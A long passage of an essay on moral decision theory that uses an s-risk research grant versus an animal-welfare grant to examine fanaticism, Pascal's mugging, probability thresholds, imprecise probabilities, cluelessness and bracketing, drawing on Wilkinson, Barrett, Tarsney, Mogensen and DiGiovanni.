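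If the donor says no, and also says no for every smaller sure benefit, then there must be two probabilities between certainty and 10^-11, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one. A chance of sparing trillions of people from torture would then be no better than a very slightly higher chance of sparing one person a headache.

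This argument requires transitivity and stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value. Scale independence makes the "yes" answer uncomfortable. Wilkinson calls both results absurd. Theories that put a limit on value generally lead to the first, and theories that ignore small probabilities lead to the second.

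### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

The remaining two arguments concern events that nobody can now affect. Wilkinson defends background independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome never changes the ranking, because it would be strange if the choice between two grants depended on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Anyone who denies the principle may have to research such facts before giving to charity.

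Even someone who accepts the principle has a problem if they reject fanaticism and are unsure what happened in Egypt. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) shows why with a small example that uses a 20% chance in place of a tiny one. Each column is equally likely, and the numbers are counts of happy lives.

| | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
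| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The past | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gamble plus the past | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing plus the past | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Stochastic dominance favours neither option until the past is included in the total. The gamble then leads to a total of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000, and the sure thing to a total of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. Because the gamble is at least as likely as the sure thing to reach any given total, stochastic dominance requires the donor to take it, even though the choice doesn't affect the past. In Wilkinson's own version, the past is independent of the gamble, so the uncertainty about the past has to have very thick tails.

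The Indology argument adds the premise that if you would reach the same judgement whatever you learned, you should reach it now. Suppose that the uncertainty is about life in the Indus Valley civilisation, which historians know less about than Egypt, and that years of digging would remove that uncertainty. Given background independence, a donor who rejects fanaticism would then conclude, whatever the digging revealed, that the gamble is no better than the sure thing. But until the digging is done, the gamble is better by stochastic dominance. The donor therefore knows what they would eventually conclude but may not conclude it now, which conflicts with the added premise.

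Barrett replies that fanatics face these problems too. If value has no upper limit, stochastic dominance contradicts the general principle that adding the same prospect to two options never changes their ranking, so fanatics can't satisfy both either. Unlike moderates, they can satisfy a weaker version of the principle that covers only prospects with finitely many outcomes. But a donor can't be certain that the distant past offered only finitely many outcomes, so in practice the weaker version gives little protection from Egyptology. Barrett's reply doesn't resolve the inconsistency in moderates' views, but it means fanatics can't claim to have avoided inconsistency themselves.

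### A rescue boat

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk argues for a conclusion that bears more directly on the donor's actual numbers. A volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat can head for just one. The captain is sure to reach the small island, where one person lives. Four people live on the large island, but the captain has only a one-in-three chance of reaching it through rough seas.

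Suppose the captain doesn't know who lives where, and every arrangement of the five people is equally likely. If the boat heads for the small island, each person has a 1/5 chance of rescue, or 3/15. If it heads for the large one, each has a 4/5 × 1/3 chance, or 4/15. The large island gives everyone better odds, so it seems the better choice. And since it doesn't matter which people survive, it should still be the better choice when the captain knows who lives where.

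The same reasoning works for any numbers, as long as the riskier rescue saves more people on average. It also appeals to people who normally ignore tiny chances, because each person only has to prefer a greater chance of survival to a smaller one. If each unit of suffering in the donor's example were a separate victim, grant A would give each potential victim about a 10^-14 chance of relief, and grant B would give each about a 10^-11 chance.

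The comparison is imperfect because the islanders exist whichever way the boat goes, whereas preventing an s-risk may mean that its victims never exist. The donor needs a further premise to count that as a rescue. Someone could also argue that a gamble almost certain to fail does not make the world as a whole better, even if each person would have chosen it.

### What else a fanatic has to accept

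Fanaticism also has strange consequences. In a St. Petersburg gamble, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 lives if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The gamble's expected value is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic who accepts a few weak principles must consider some gamble of this kind better than any prize it could give.

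Barrett describes how a fanatic could lose money this way. The fanatic owns one such gamble and pays a small fee to swap it for a slightly better one. The second gamble then produces a finite result. The fanatic now prefers the original gamble and will pay any finite price to get it back.

A more practical consequence for a funder is that the argument from vast stakes applies to happiness as well as suffering. Bostrom used it for happy lives when he valued a minute cut in existential risk at 100 million of them. If the donor counts happiness and suffering on one scale, an adviser's offer of a 10^-11 chance of creating 10^21 units of bliss has ten times the expected value of grant B. A donor who focuses on suffering can reject that offer, but because of that focus rather than the size of the number.

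Infinite stakes are a problem even for a donor who focuses on suffering. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to the certainty of a finite one. A fanatical donor would therefore choose a project with a 10^-30 chance of preventing infinite suffering over grant B, or any other grant that prevents a finite amount. If infinite bliss and infinite suffering are both possible, the expected value may be undefined, as in the model of endlessly spreading civilisations.

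One suggestion is that a fanatic might end up supporting much the same projects as everyone else, because a flourishing civilisation is probably in the best position to achieve infinite value if anyone can. A donor could similarly hope that a civilisation which takes suffering seriously is the one most likely to prevent an infinite amount of it. But the reasons would be odd. For a fanatic, the main reason to avoid smoking might be that you could live long enough for someone to give you infinite value.

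### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest way to avoid counting very small probabilities is to treat those below some threshold as zero. Barrett lists several proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 in 1777, and the mathematician Condorcet 1 in 144,768 in 1785. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) suggested 1 in two quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16.

The 1% chance of an s-risk is far above all of these thresholds. The 10^-11 chance that the grant matters is ten million times smaller than Buffon's threshold and 20,000 times larger than Monton's. A donor who otherwise follows expected value would therefore choose grant A under Buffon's threshold and grant B under Monton's. Better estimates wouldn't help much, because the adviser's ranges for the chance of the s-risk and the effect of the grant give a result between 10^-15 (both at the low end) and 10^-7 (both at the high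 end), which is always below Buffon's threshold and above Monton's.

The donor must also decide what the threshold applies to. Applying it to each outcome fails, because every outcome is improbable if you describe it in enough detail. A more careful rule, tail discounting, ignores the best and worst outcomes of each option up to the threshold. But with Buffon's threshold, this rule removes only the worst 0.01% of futures in the donor's example. The s-risk has a probability of 1%, so nearly all of it is still counted and grant B keeps its advantage of about 1,000 to 1. If the s-risk had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the rule would ignore it entirely. Tail discounting therefore depends on the probability of the catastrophe, but the donor is worried about the probability of making a difference.

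Barrett prefers to apply the threshold to the difference an option makes, which matches the worry much better. With Buffon's threshold, grant B then counts for nothing.

The harm from ignoring very small probabilities becomes clear when many such choices add up. Imagine 10^11 equally likely ways the world could be. In each, 10^20 units of suffering lie ahead, and a different research grant would prevent them. Someone who ignores 10^-11 chances and considers these grants one at a time will choose animal welfare work every time, preventing 10^6 units with each choice and 10^17 in total. Funding all the research would have prevented 10^20 units for certain, because exactly one of the grants was bound to succeed.

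This argument adapts a proof by Tarsney, who shows that any rule for ignoring very small probabilities leads to circular preferences, in which each option is better than the one before it, yet the first is better than the last. The proof assumes only that for every outcome there is a better one, and that getting a better outcome for certain beats getting a worse one for certain. Tarsney concedes that the cycles can be enormously long. A donor with 1 million dollars will never complete one, but a large community of donors who all follow the rule could collectively neglect something important.

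Tarsney concludes that rationality may require neither fanaticism nor its opposite. People could leave some options unranked and mostly turn down long shots, as long as their later choices are consistent with their earlier ones. On that view, the donor may choose either grant.

### Limiting how much value can count

A donor could instead hold that the badness of suffering levels off, so that beyond some point more victims hardly make an outcome worse. In the example, grant A is the better choice if preventing an s-risk can never count for more than 10^17 units, since 10^-11 × 10^17 = 10^6. But then an s-risk with 1,000 times as many victims as another could be no worse, which is hard to accept for someone who became interested in s-risks because of their scale.

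Limits also bring back the problem of distant events. If beings on other planets already suffer so much that the total is near the limit, preventing suffering on Earth hardly matters, even when success is certain. Limits also don't reliably prevent very small probabilities from deciding what to do. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite exclude a conspiracy theory that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already near the upper limit and further benefits count for almost nothing. So an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true can be better than one that helps everyone only if it is false.

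### Requiring only what dominance requires

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) tries to separate ordinary risks from Pascal's mugging without choosing a probability threshold. On this proposal, an option is irrational only if another option stochastically dominates it. The rule is less permissive than it sounds because, as the example with the past showed, uncertainty about the rest of the world can make a gamble dominate a sure thing. Tarsney argues that with enough background uncertainty, most ordinary gambles with a higher expected value dominate their alternatives. This happens much less easily when the higher expected value comes from minuscule chances of extreme payoffs.

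Grant A improves every outcome by a million units. Grant B can dominate it only if no million-unit range of background suffering (suffering that neither grant affects) has a probability much above 10^-11. The donor's uncertainty about background suffering must therefore spread over at least about 10^17 units. The possible amount of background suffering must also have no upper limit, since otherwise the worst case under grant B would be a million units worse than under grant A.

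Uncertainty about life on other planets might be that great. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney's reasoning requires people to accept many long shots with probabilities of at least one in 10^9, and probably some far less likely ones. Grant B's chance is 100 times smaller, so it is unclear whether the donor would be free to decline it. A drawback of this approach is that the answer depends on what the donor believes about distant galaxies.

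### Leaving the threshold vague

Barrett's moderate position combines the threshold on differences with the claim that the threshold is vague. It treats the chain of trade-offs like the puzzle about heaps of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Likewise, no single 0.1% reduction seems to make a probability negligible, but some probabilities clearly are negligible.

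Barrett admits that the position sometimes violates stochastic dominance and can lead people to pay for a series of swaps that leaves them where they started. He thinks that fanatics face even worse losses, and that the intuition against fanaticism is strong enough to decide the matter. This is a reasonable defence of moderation in general, but it probably doesn't settle the donor's choice about grant B. Buffon's and Monton's thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, and 10^-11 lies between them. If the threshold is vague, a 1-in-100 chance clearly counts and a 1-in-10^100 chance clearly doesn't, but grant B's chance is probably a borderline case.

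A blog post, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), goes further and proposes doing without the theory when it leads to paradox, as people did for most of history. That may be sensible in the thought experiment about the devil at a deathbed. But s-risks are a distinct cause because the values at stake are huge, so a donor who drops the theory whenever values are huge still needs another way to compare the grants.

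A donor might also divide their confidence between these views. Beckstead and Thomas warn that if people handle uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility, any confidence in a reckless theory makes them reckless. In the running example, suppose the donor divides their confidence between an expected-value view, on which grant B counts in full, and a view on which it counts for nothing. At the adviser's original ratio of 1,000, grant B wins if the donor gives the expected-value view more than 0.1% of their confidence. At the corrected ratio of 2.5, the donor must give it more than 40%.

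### Whether work on s-risks is fanatical

The Center for Reducing Suffering accepts, for the sake of argument, that people may ignore extremely small probabilities, but argues that s-risks are not that improbable. Like Baumann, it points to the many separate ways an s-risk could arise. Ruling out digital minds, for example, would not rule out s-risks involving farmed animals or authoritarian control. The mechanisms are also familiar, since cruelty, indifference and nature already cause great suffering. New technology keeps creating ways to cause harm, as nuclear weapons did in the last century. And in a larger population, even a disaster affecting a tiny fraction could cause astronomical suffering.

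These are good reasons not to dismiss s-risks as a subject, but they support the 1% chance of an s-risk, not the 10^-11 chance that grant B matters. Suppose the donor discovers new pathways that raise the chance of an s-risk from 1% to 2%. If grant B does nothing about those pathways, its chance of mattering stays at 10^-11. If it reduces the risk from all pathways, old and new, by the same proportion, that chance doubles to 2 × 10^-11. Even if an s-risk were certain without further work, a relative reduction of one part in a billion would give the grant a 10^-9 chance of mattering, which is one hundred-thousandth of Buffon's threshold. Population growth raises the stakes but doesn't change that chance, or lowers it if each person has less influence in a larger population.

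Whether grant B is a fanatical bet therefore depends mostly on how much the research can reduce the risk. If the s-risk is 1%, the grant would have to cut it by a hundredth, to 0.99%, to reach Buffon's threshold, and nobody expects $1 million to do that.

People accept small chances of making a difference in other parts of life, such as voting and work on existential risks like nuclear war, both of which Tarsney mentions. Suppose, for illustration, that one vote has a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding a national election. Suppose also that the risk of nuclear war this century is 10%, and that one person's career reduces that risk by a millionth of its size. That person then has a 1-in-10-million chance of preventing the war. Under Buffon's threshold, both chances would be ignored, yet few people would call the voter or the nuclear expert a fanatic.

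The comparison shows that a small chance of being decisive does not by itself make a project absurd, but it only partly supports grant B. On these figures, the vote is about 1,700 times as likely to matter as the grant, and the career is 10,000 times as likely. Analysts can also estimate the chance of a tied election from past results, while the adviser's one part in a billion is a guess. And many people vote for reasons unrelated to deciding the result.

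The effects of many grants like B may add up, as votes do. If they simply add, and each 1 million dollars cuts the s-risk by one part in a billion, then cutting it by 1% of its size would cost 10 trillion dollars. A donor who thinks a serious research field could do this for far less has a reason to raise the adviser's figure, while one who doubts that any amount of research would do it has a reason to lower the figure, perhaps to zero.

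This is also one of the main differences between the adviser and Pascal's mugger. Nobody believes that paying a million muggers would produce a reasonable chance of a fortune. The mugger offers no mechanism, and no evidence for the stakes beyond the mugger's word. As with the dropped pencil, the opposite effect is about as plausible, so the two possibilities cancel. The adviser can at least point to known causes of suffering and explain how research might affect them.

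However, the difference is one of degree. If grant B has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, nine-tenths of its effect cancels too, and it changes the probability of an s-risk by only 10^-12 on net. If the donor questions the 10^-11 and the adviser replies that the stakes might be 10^24 units instead of 10^20, the adviser has started to argue like the mugger.

Kowalczyk suggests that long shots can feel wrong even when the adviser is honest and fanaticism is true. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives on average. If the expert's probability could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion either way, the true average lies anywhere between 0.25 and 2.25 lives, so the donor can't tell whether the donation is better than saving one life for certain. The adviser's range for the effect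 of grant B is far wider. With the other two guesses held fixed, the grant is exactly as good as grant A at the low end and a million times better at the high end. A donor's unease about grant B may come less from how small 10^-11 is than from nobody knowing whether it is the right number.

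## What to do when no single probability is justified

The donor's estimate that grant B is worth 2.5 times as much as grant A assumes a 55% chance that the research helps. If the chance is 52%, the two grants are worth the same. The donor can't explain why the chance should be 55% rather than 51% or 47%. More reading may not help, since nobody has yet seen research on s-risks succeed or fail.

### Being unsure of a number and having no reason for one

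Uncertainty about a probability is often harmless. Suppose the research has a 40% chance of helping if one theory is true and a 60% chance if the other is. If the donor has good evidence that the two theories are equally likely, the overall chance is 50%. Grant B then does as much harm as good on average, and the donor should fund grant A.

Suppose the donor has no idea how likely each theory is. If the second, optimistic theory gets a weight of w, the overall chance is 40% + 20% × w, which exceeds 52% when w is above 60%. Averaging the theories still requires an arbitrary choice, because the donor would have to judge whether w is above 60%, and this is no easier than judging whether the research helps.

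Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, discusses an example by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, while the chance for black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first makes sense only if black is less likely than red and the second only if it is more likely. These people seem to be avoiding bets whose odds they don't know.

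Some philosophers represent such beliefs with imprecise probabilities. A person then has a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The set contains every probability that the evidence leaves open, called the admissible probabilities. For the black ball, these run from 0 to 2/3. For the chance that grant B helps, we will use an invented range of 40% to 60%.

### Ranking the grants under every admissible probability

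With a set of probabilities, each option has a set of expected values, so the donor can't simply choose the option with the highest. Mogensen examines the maximality rule, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every admissible probability. If each option has the higher expected value under some of them, neither is better, and the donor may choose either.

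If p is the chance that the research helps, grant B's value relative to grant A is

25 × (p − (1 − p)) = 25 × (2p − 1)

| Chance that the research helps | Value of grant B, with grant A at 1 |
|---|---|
| 40% | −5 |
| 45% | −2.5 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 52% | 1 |
| 55% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 5 |

Grant B does five times as much harm as grant A does good at one end of the range, and five times as much good as grant A at the other. Neither grant is better under every admissible probability, so the donor can't rank them.

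This is different from a tie, in which a small bonus to either grant would make it the better choice. If another funder added 1% to grant B, its value would range from −5.05 to 5.05, and the donor still couldn't rank the grants.

Imprecise probabilities don't always prevent a ranking. If the donor could narrow the range to between 53% and 60%, grant B would be worth 1.5 to 5 times as much as grant A, and the donor could choose it without knowing the exact figure. The two grants are worth the same at 52%, so a range that includes 52% wouldn't settle which is better.

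The multiplier of 25 isn't firm either, because it depends on the donor's prior. If that prior were between half and twice as wide, even a donor certain of the 55% could value grant B at 0.24 to 1,000 times grant A.

One fault of the maximality rule is that it can let you pass up a guaranteed gain. In a case by the philosopher Adam Elga, someone offers you two bets in quick succession. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Suppose the probability of the claim could be anything from 10% to 80%. Each bet then has a negative expected value under some admissible probability, so the rule allows you to turn down both bets and miss the $5.

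A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. The donor would then fund grant A, whose value is 1, because grant B's value could be −5. Mogensen replies that rationality may allow this much pessimism but surely doesn't require it, and adds that the rule may require its followers to pay to avoid free information. Mogensen knows of no rule that is better overall than maximality, but concludes only that nobody can rule maximality out.

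### From bed nets to the far future

The problem of unforeseeable consequences is older than the debate about s-risks. Mogensen retells a story in which a boy in Passau saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. An action's effects can continue for as long as there is anyone to feel them, and the philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are therefore clueless about which actions have the best consequences.

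One answer is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in the expected value. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepted this for some cases. If you delay a driver by a few seconds, you may change which children people conceive for centuries, but you have no reason to expect the change to be for the worse. Greaves thought other cases were harder, because there are some reasons to expect one action's unforeseeable effects to be much better than another's, some reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves called this complex cluelessness.

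Mogensen applies the idea to a choice between two charities that looks easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out bed nets, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved a young child's life for about $4,500. But saving children may make the population larger or smaller, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. Studies have reached different conclusions about which effect is stronger. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. If the long-term future matters as much as many longtermists think, a tiny change in that risk outweighs the children's lives.

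Mogensen therefore thinks that some admissible probabilities favour Make-A-Wish. On the maximality rule, a donor who cares only about doing the most good then has no reason to prefer either the bed nets or the wishes. Mogensen admits that he can't prove the range of admissible probabilities is this wide, and relies largely on a widely shared intuition. This gap matters because the same rule would favour bed nets if the range were narrower.

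### DiGiovanni's unawareness argument

DiGiovanni extended the argument in a series of posts in 2025 and restated it in June 2026. He wrote a beginner's guide to reducing s-risks and comes from the research community whose work the argument threatens. He starts from the problem of unawareness, which is that people have never thought of many of the possible outcomes of their actions and know others only as rough descriptions, such as "AI takes over", that cover very different futures.

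The argument concerns impartial reasons, which give weight to everyone's welfare, however distant. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, divides it into three premises.

The normative premise is that we are justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds only if we have some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences of both, would give the first a higher expected value. We don't have to do the calculation, but a rule of thumb that favours the action is enough only if we can explain why the rule tracks the action's total consequences.

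The conceptual premise is that if we understand the consequences vaguely enough, we have no basis for expecting our idealised self to prefer either action or to find them equal. DiGiovanni rejects precise expected values in such cases and denies that we must always have a best guess about which action is better.

According to the empirical premise, our understanding of any two actions really is that vague, so nobody has an impartial justification for preferring one to the other. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because people can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on the sum of all consequences.

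### How the model works

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) adapts expected value to this situation. The decision-maker lists the futures they can think of and adds a catch-all for everything else. Each item on the list covers many more specific futures. An AI takeover, for example, might leave humans with nothing or with 1% of the reachable universe. The decision-maker gives each specific future a value, and uses a set of probability distributions because no single one is justified. One distribution might put 80% on the first version of the takeover and 20% on the second, and another might reverse these figures. Each strategy has an expected value under each distribution, and one strategy is better than another only if its expected value is higher under all of them.

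DiGiovanni's worked example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have harmful goals. The model has four possible long-term futures: rule by AI, rule by fairly benevolent people, rule by malevolent people, and everything else. Each future has a value on an arbitrary scale, and the research changes its probability. DiGiovanni makes three pairs of estimates, all of which he considers plausible, and the two estimates in each pair differ mainly in one respect.

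| What differs within the pair | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A future ruled by benevolent people is worth 2.0, or only 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research lowers the chance of AI rule by 0.5 percentage points, or raises it by as much | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The research raises the chance of benevolent rule by 0.2 percentage points, or by only 0.04 | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

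The total changes sign each time. DiGiovanni acknowledges that he made the numbers up, since he argues that nobody has a reason to choose narrower ranges. The example shows that plausible inputs can reverse the result, but it doesn't show that the evidence permits all those inputs, which is the point his opponents can most easily dispute. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work against AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly understate how often such work could backfire.

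He thinks the ranges must be wide for two reasons. First, people don't discover possible outcomes at random. They may think of more outcomes that favour acting, or more that interest them, so the outcomes they know about are a poor guide to the rest. Second, sorting futures into finer categories soon stops helping. Ten yes-or-no questions already produce 1,024 categories, and each would still contain very different futures.

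S-risk work faces all of these problems. One of DiGiovanni's own examples is advocacy for the welfare of digital minds, a natural use for grant B. It might prevent terrible cruelty, but it might also make people sympathise with dangerous AI systems and help those systems take control. He separates two conditions for a project. Its intended outcome must be better overall, and it must bring about that outcome without side effects that outweigh the benefit. For a donor focused on suffering, preventing an s-risk looks like a safer aim than most, but it could still make things worse if another civilisation then caused even more suffering in the same region of space. The second condition is at least as hard to meet for s-risks as for other causes, since the research itself could backfire.

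The value of 1 in the comparison is not grant A's total value either, because the evidence for its 1 million units covers only the animals it helps directly. Less farming could also change how much land is left to wild animals, and a campaign could change how later generations treat other species.

Even if it were, grant A would not automatically be the better choice. Only grant A would be better than doing nothing under every admissible probability, but DiGiovanni points out that a reliably positive option isn't necessarily better than an unreliable one. That applies here because grant B is worth five times as much as grant A at a probability of 60%.

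### Best guesses, cancellation and intuition

The most practical reply is that people decide better when they commit to a number. Shulman argues that vaguer probabilities lead to worse decisions and predictions, and Lewis makes a similar case for precise estimates. DiGiovanni answers that calling decisions "better" assumes some standard. If the standard is average success over past problems, someone still has to show that those problems resemble this one. The critics' case is strong for elections and grant deadlines, where forecasters can check their results. For grant B, a comparison between donors who use precise probabilities and donors who use imprecise ones is centuries away, if it ever becomes possible.

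DiGiovanni is right to reject the related argument that there must be a best guess because the donor has to choose something. A donor who has to choose between two envelopes will pick one, even if there is no impartial reason to prefer it.

MacAskill and Soares argue that if we have no idea whether unknown effects are good or bad, we can treat them as zero on average and go by the effects we can estimate. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of these effects is no reason to assume they balance exactly. He adds that discovering a new consideration should also change what people expect of the considerations they haven't discovered. A commenter, Robi Rahman, objects that such a discovery would be good news, since a donor could correct the estimate and act on it. DiGiovanni answers that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions and doesn't settle how to combine them.

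Cancellation is convincing for effects like the delayed driver's, but much less so for grant B, where the donor can name reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms. Those benefits and harms would also have to balance quite closely. At 55%, grant B leads grant A by 1.5 units per dollar, while the research does 25 units of good or harm. An average shift of 1.5 units against grant B, or 6% of the 25, would erase its lead.

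Lewis also suggests that our intuitions about which action is better are at least slightly more accurate than chance, as forecasters' quick guesses about politics are, and that this is enough to choose. DiGiovanni accepts that success in forecasting is some evidence for this. But intuitions may also follow things other than the truth, such as which ideas occur to us, and he sees no clear way to weigh this possibility against the evidence from forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's results support his caution, since the organisers could infer almost nothing about people's long-range beliefs from their short-range accuracy. Even if intuitions are slightly better than chance, that might not be enough. If the donor's intuition raised the chance that the research helps from 50% to 51%, grant B would be worth only half as much as grant A.

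### The cost of leaving options unranked

Other critics argue that refusing to rank options is itself irrational. Suppose the donor has pledged the money to grant B. The donor is willing to switch to grant A, since neither is better, and then to a slightly smaller version of grant B, for the same reason. These two permissible choices leave the donor with a worse version of the original grant, and someone who charged for each switch could exploit this.

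DiGiovanni answers that the argument treats each choice as if earlier ones were irrelevant. A donor who remembers having had the full grant B can refuse the smaller one. Tarsney took a similar view of people who leave long shots unranked. This seems a good reply to the threat of exploitation, as long as the donor keeps track of past choices.

A harder case comes from the philosopher Caspar Hare. In a version with the two grants, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes gets grant A and which gets grant B, then adds $10 to the left envelope. Each envelope is equally likely to contain either grant, so it seems obvious that the donor should take the left one. But if the donor could see inside, the extra $10 would not make either grant better than the other. The donor therefore prefers the left envelope while knowing that this preference would disappear with more information. This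 conflicts with the plausible principle that people should defer to their better-informed selves.

DiGiovanni correctly responds that principles of this kind don't show which option has the better expected consequences, so they can't justify choosing grant A or grant B. But the case still counts against the maximality rule, because it shows that the rule can conflict with a principle most people would accept.

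The EA Forum held an essay competition on the argument in August 2026. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report that it drew 76 entries and that the judges (Mogensen, DiGiovanni and the researcher Jesse Clifton) had not significantly changed their minds. They withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, since two of the three judges are known for defending versions of it.

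In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which won the first prize, Thornley (2026) accepts imprecise probabilities and shows that some choices are still better than others. Suppose one option saves 40 people for certain, another saves 100 if some claim is true, and a third saves 100 if it is false. If the claim's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, neither gamble beats the certain 40 under every probability. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 people on average whatever the probability is, so it is better than saving 40 for certain.

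Thornley recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one admissible probability and avoiding any that is best under none. This rule is hard to apply. Thornley proposed comparing an option with its neighbours, for example by asking whether giving $5.00 could ever be better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. After a commenter found a flaw, Thornley conceded that this test doesn't work and that the alternative is much harder to run. Clifton objects that being best under one probability is little reason to choose an option that may be terrible under another. The donor's grants fit this description. Grant A is best at 40% and grant B is best at 60%, so Thornley's rule allows both.

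Vinding, who entered under a pseudonym and shared second place, objects that maximality is too sensitive to outliers. A single dissenting probability turns a clear preference into no preference at all. He suggests measuring preference by degrees. One possible formula is

degree of preference = difference between the midpoints ÷ sum of the half-widths

For a chance of 40% to 60%, grant B's values have a midpoint of 0 and a half-width of 5. Grant A's value is fixed at 1, so the donor should prefer grant A to a degree of 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. This is more informative than "no ranking". However, Clifton doubts that anyone can say where such ranges end, and the example supports his doubt. If the lower end moves from 40% to 45%, grant B's midpoint becomes 1.25 and its half-width 3.75, so the donor should prefer grant B, to a degree of about 0.07. A donor who can't justify a single probability of 55% probably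 can't justify choosing 40% over 45% as the lower end.

### Whether ordinary choices survive

Ngo argues that unawareness affects every decision. People can't foresee all the consequences of changing jobs or crossing a road, yet nobody thinks they are clueless about those choices. So unawareness alone can't make choices about the far future impossible to compare.

DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. Someone who eats a sandwich understands roughly how food works and has eaten many sandwiches safely, so any reasonable way of filling in the missing details gives the same answer. But people understand little about what produces the total consequences of an action, and they have often discovered considerations that reversed earlier conclusions. DiGiovanni draws the line where the comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about the missing details.

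This is a reasonable criterion, but people still have to judge whether a given decision meets it. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) suggests starting with a simple case, in which pressing a button would certainly cause a catastrophe, and adding realistic complications one at a time to see where a justified preference becomes arbitrary. DiGiovanni applies his empirical premise to any pair of actions, so it is false as stated if even one real decision comes before that point, though Buhler doesn't claim to have found one.

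The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that no two actions can ever be compared. It is a much weaker defence of grant B, whose value depends on how unknown civilisations will treat minds that don't yet exist. A donor could reject DiGiovanni's universal conclusion and still agree with him about grant B.

### Setting aside the effects that nobody can judge

DiGiovanni notes that what a donor should do depends on which premise they reject. Someone who believes in best guesses should look for the option that does best after accounting for as many remote considerations as possible. Someone who instead rejects the normative premise may ignore the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. Clifton has defended this second approach, known as bracketing, and Kollin and colleagues formalized it in 2025.

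In the donor's case, bracketing seems to favour grant A. Grant A will clearly make the animals on farms today better off, while almost everyone whom grant B might help or harm lives in a future that the donor can't predict. If the donor brackets that future, the only thing left to consider about grant B is its cost.

The result depends on how one does the bracketing. Suppose a project would make Ann worse off by 1 unit and give Bob and Carol a combined gain of 5 units. Nobody knows how the change would be divided between Bob and Carol, and either of them could gain 15 units or lose 10. In bottom-up bracketing, one considers each person separately. Ann is clearly worse off and the effects on Bob and Carol are unclear, so only Ann's loss counts and the project is bad. In top-down bracketing, one looks for the largest group whose total is clear. All three people together gain 4 units, so the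 project is good.

An entrant calling themselves Impartial Partially defended the bottom-up version of bracketing in the competition and shared second place. They argued that our reasons to help come from particular people, so an unclear effect on Bob and an unclear effect on Carol can't override a definite loss to Ann. DiGiovanni found this fairly persuasive but suspects that the best versions of bracketing won't guide action. He thinks bed nets would be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and that it is unclear how the benefits and harms balance. Mogensen raises a problem about who counts as the same person. If we give a name to "whoever will live in this place", we can turn an unclear effect into a definite loss for someone.

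Both problems could affect grant A. If the donor can tell that it will harm some wild animals, they can't count only the farm animals. Bracketing still favours grant A more than grant B, because the donor can judge at least some of grant A's effects. But bracketing doesn't amount to a simple rule that only near-term effects count.

Vinding offers another way to act, without accepting that we are clueless. Someone might put 95% of their confidence in a view on which all consequences count, and 5% in one on which only reasonably foreseeable consequences count. If the first view doesn't favor any option, they can follow the second, however little confidence they have in it. On a view that counts only consequences in the next few decades, the donor should probably choose grant A.

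DiGiovanni accepts that a view with very little support could settle a decision if every other view that favours an option favoured the same one. He doubts that they would. Suppose a donation makes the slaughter of farm animals less painful but also raises the price of meat from large animals, which eventually increases the suffering of wild animals. A view with a short horizon would favour the donation, but one with a longer horizon might oppose it. The donor would have to decide how much weight to give each horizon, and choosing those weights looks as arbitrary as choosing the original probability.

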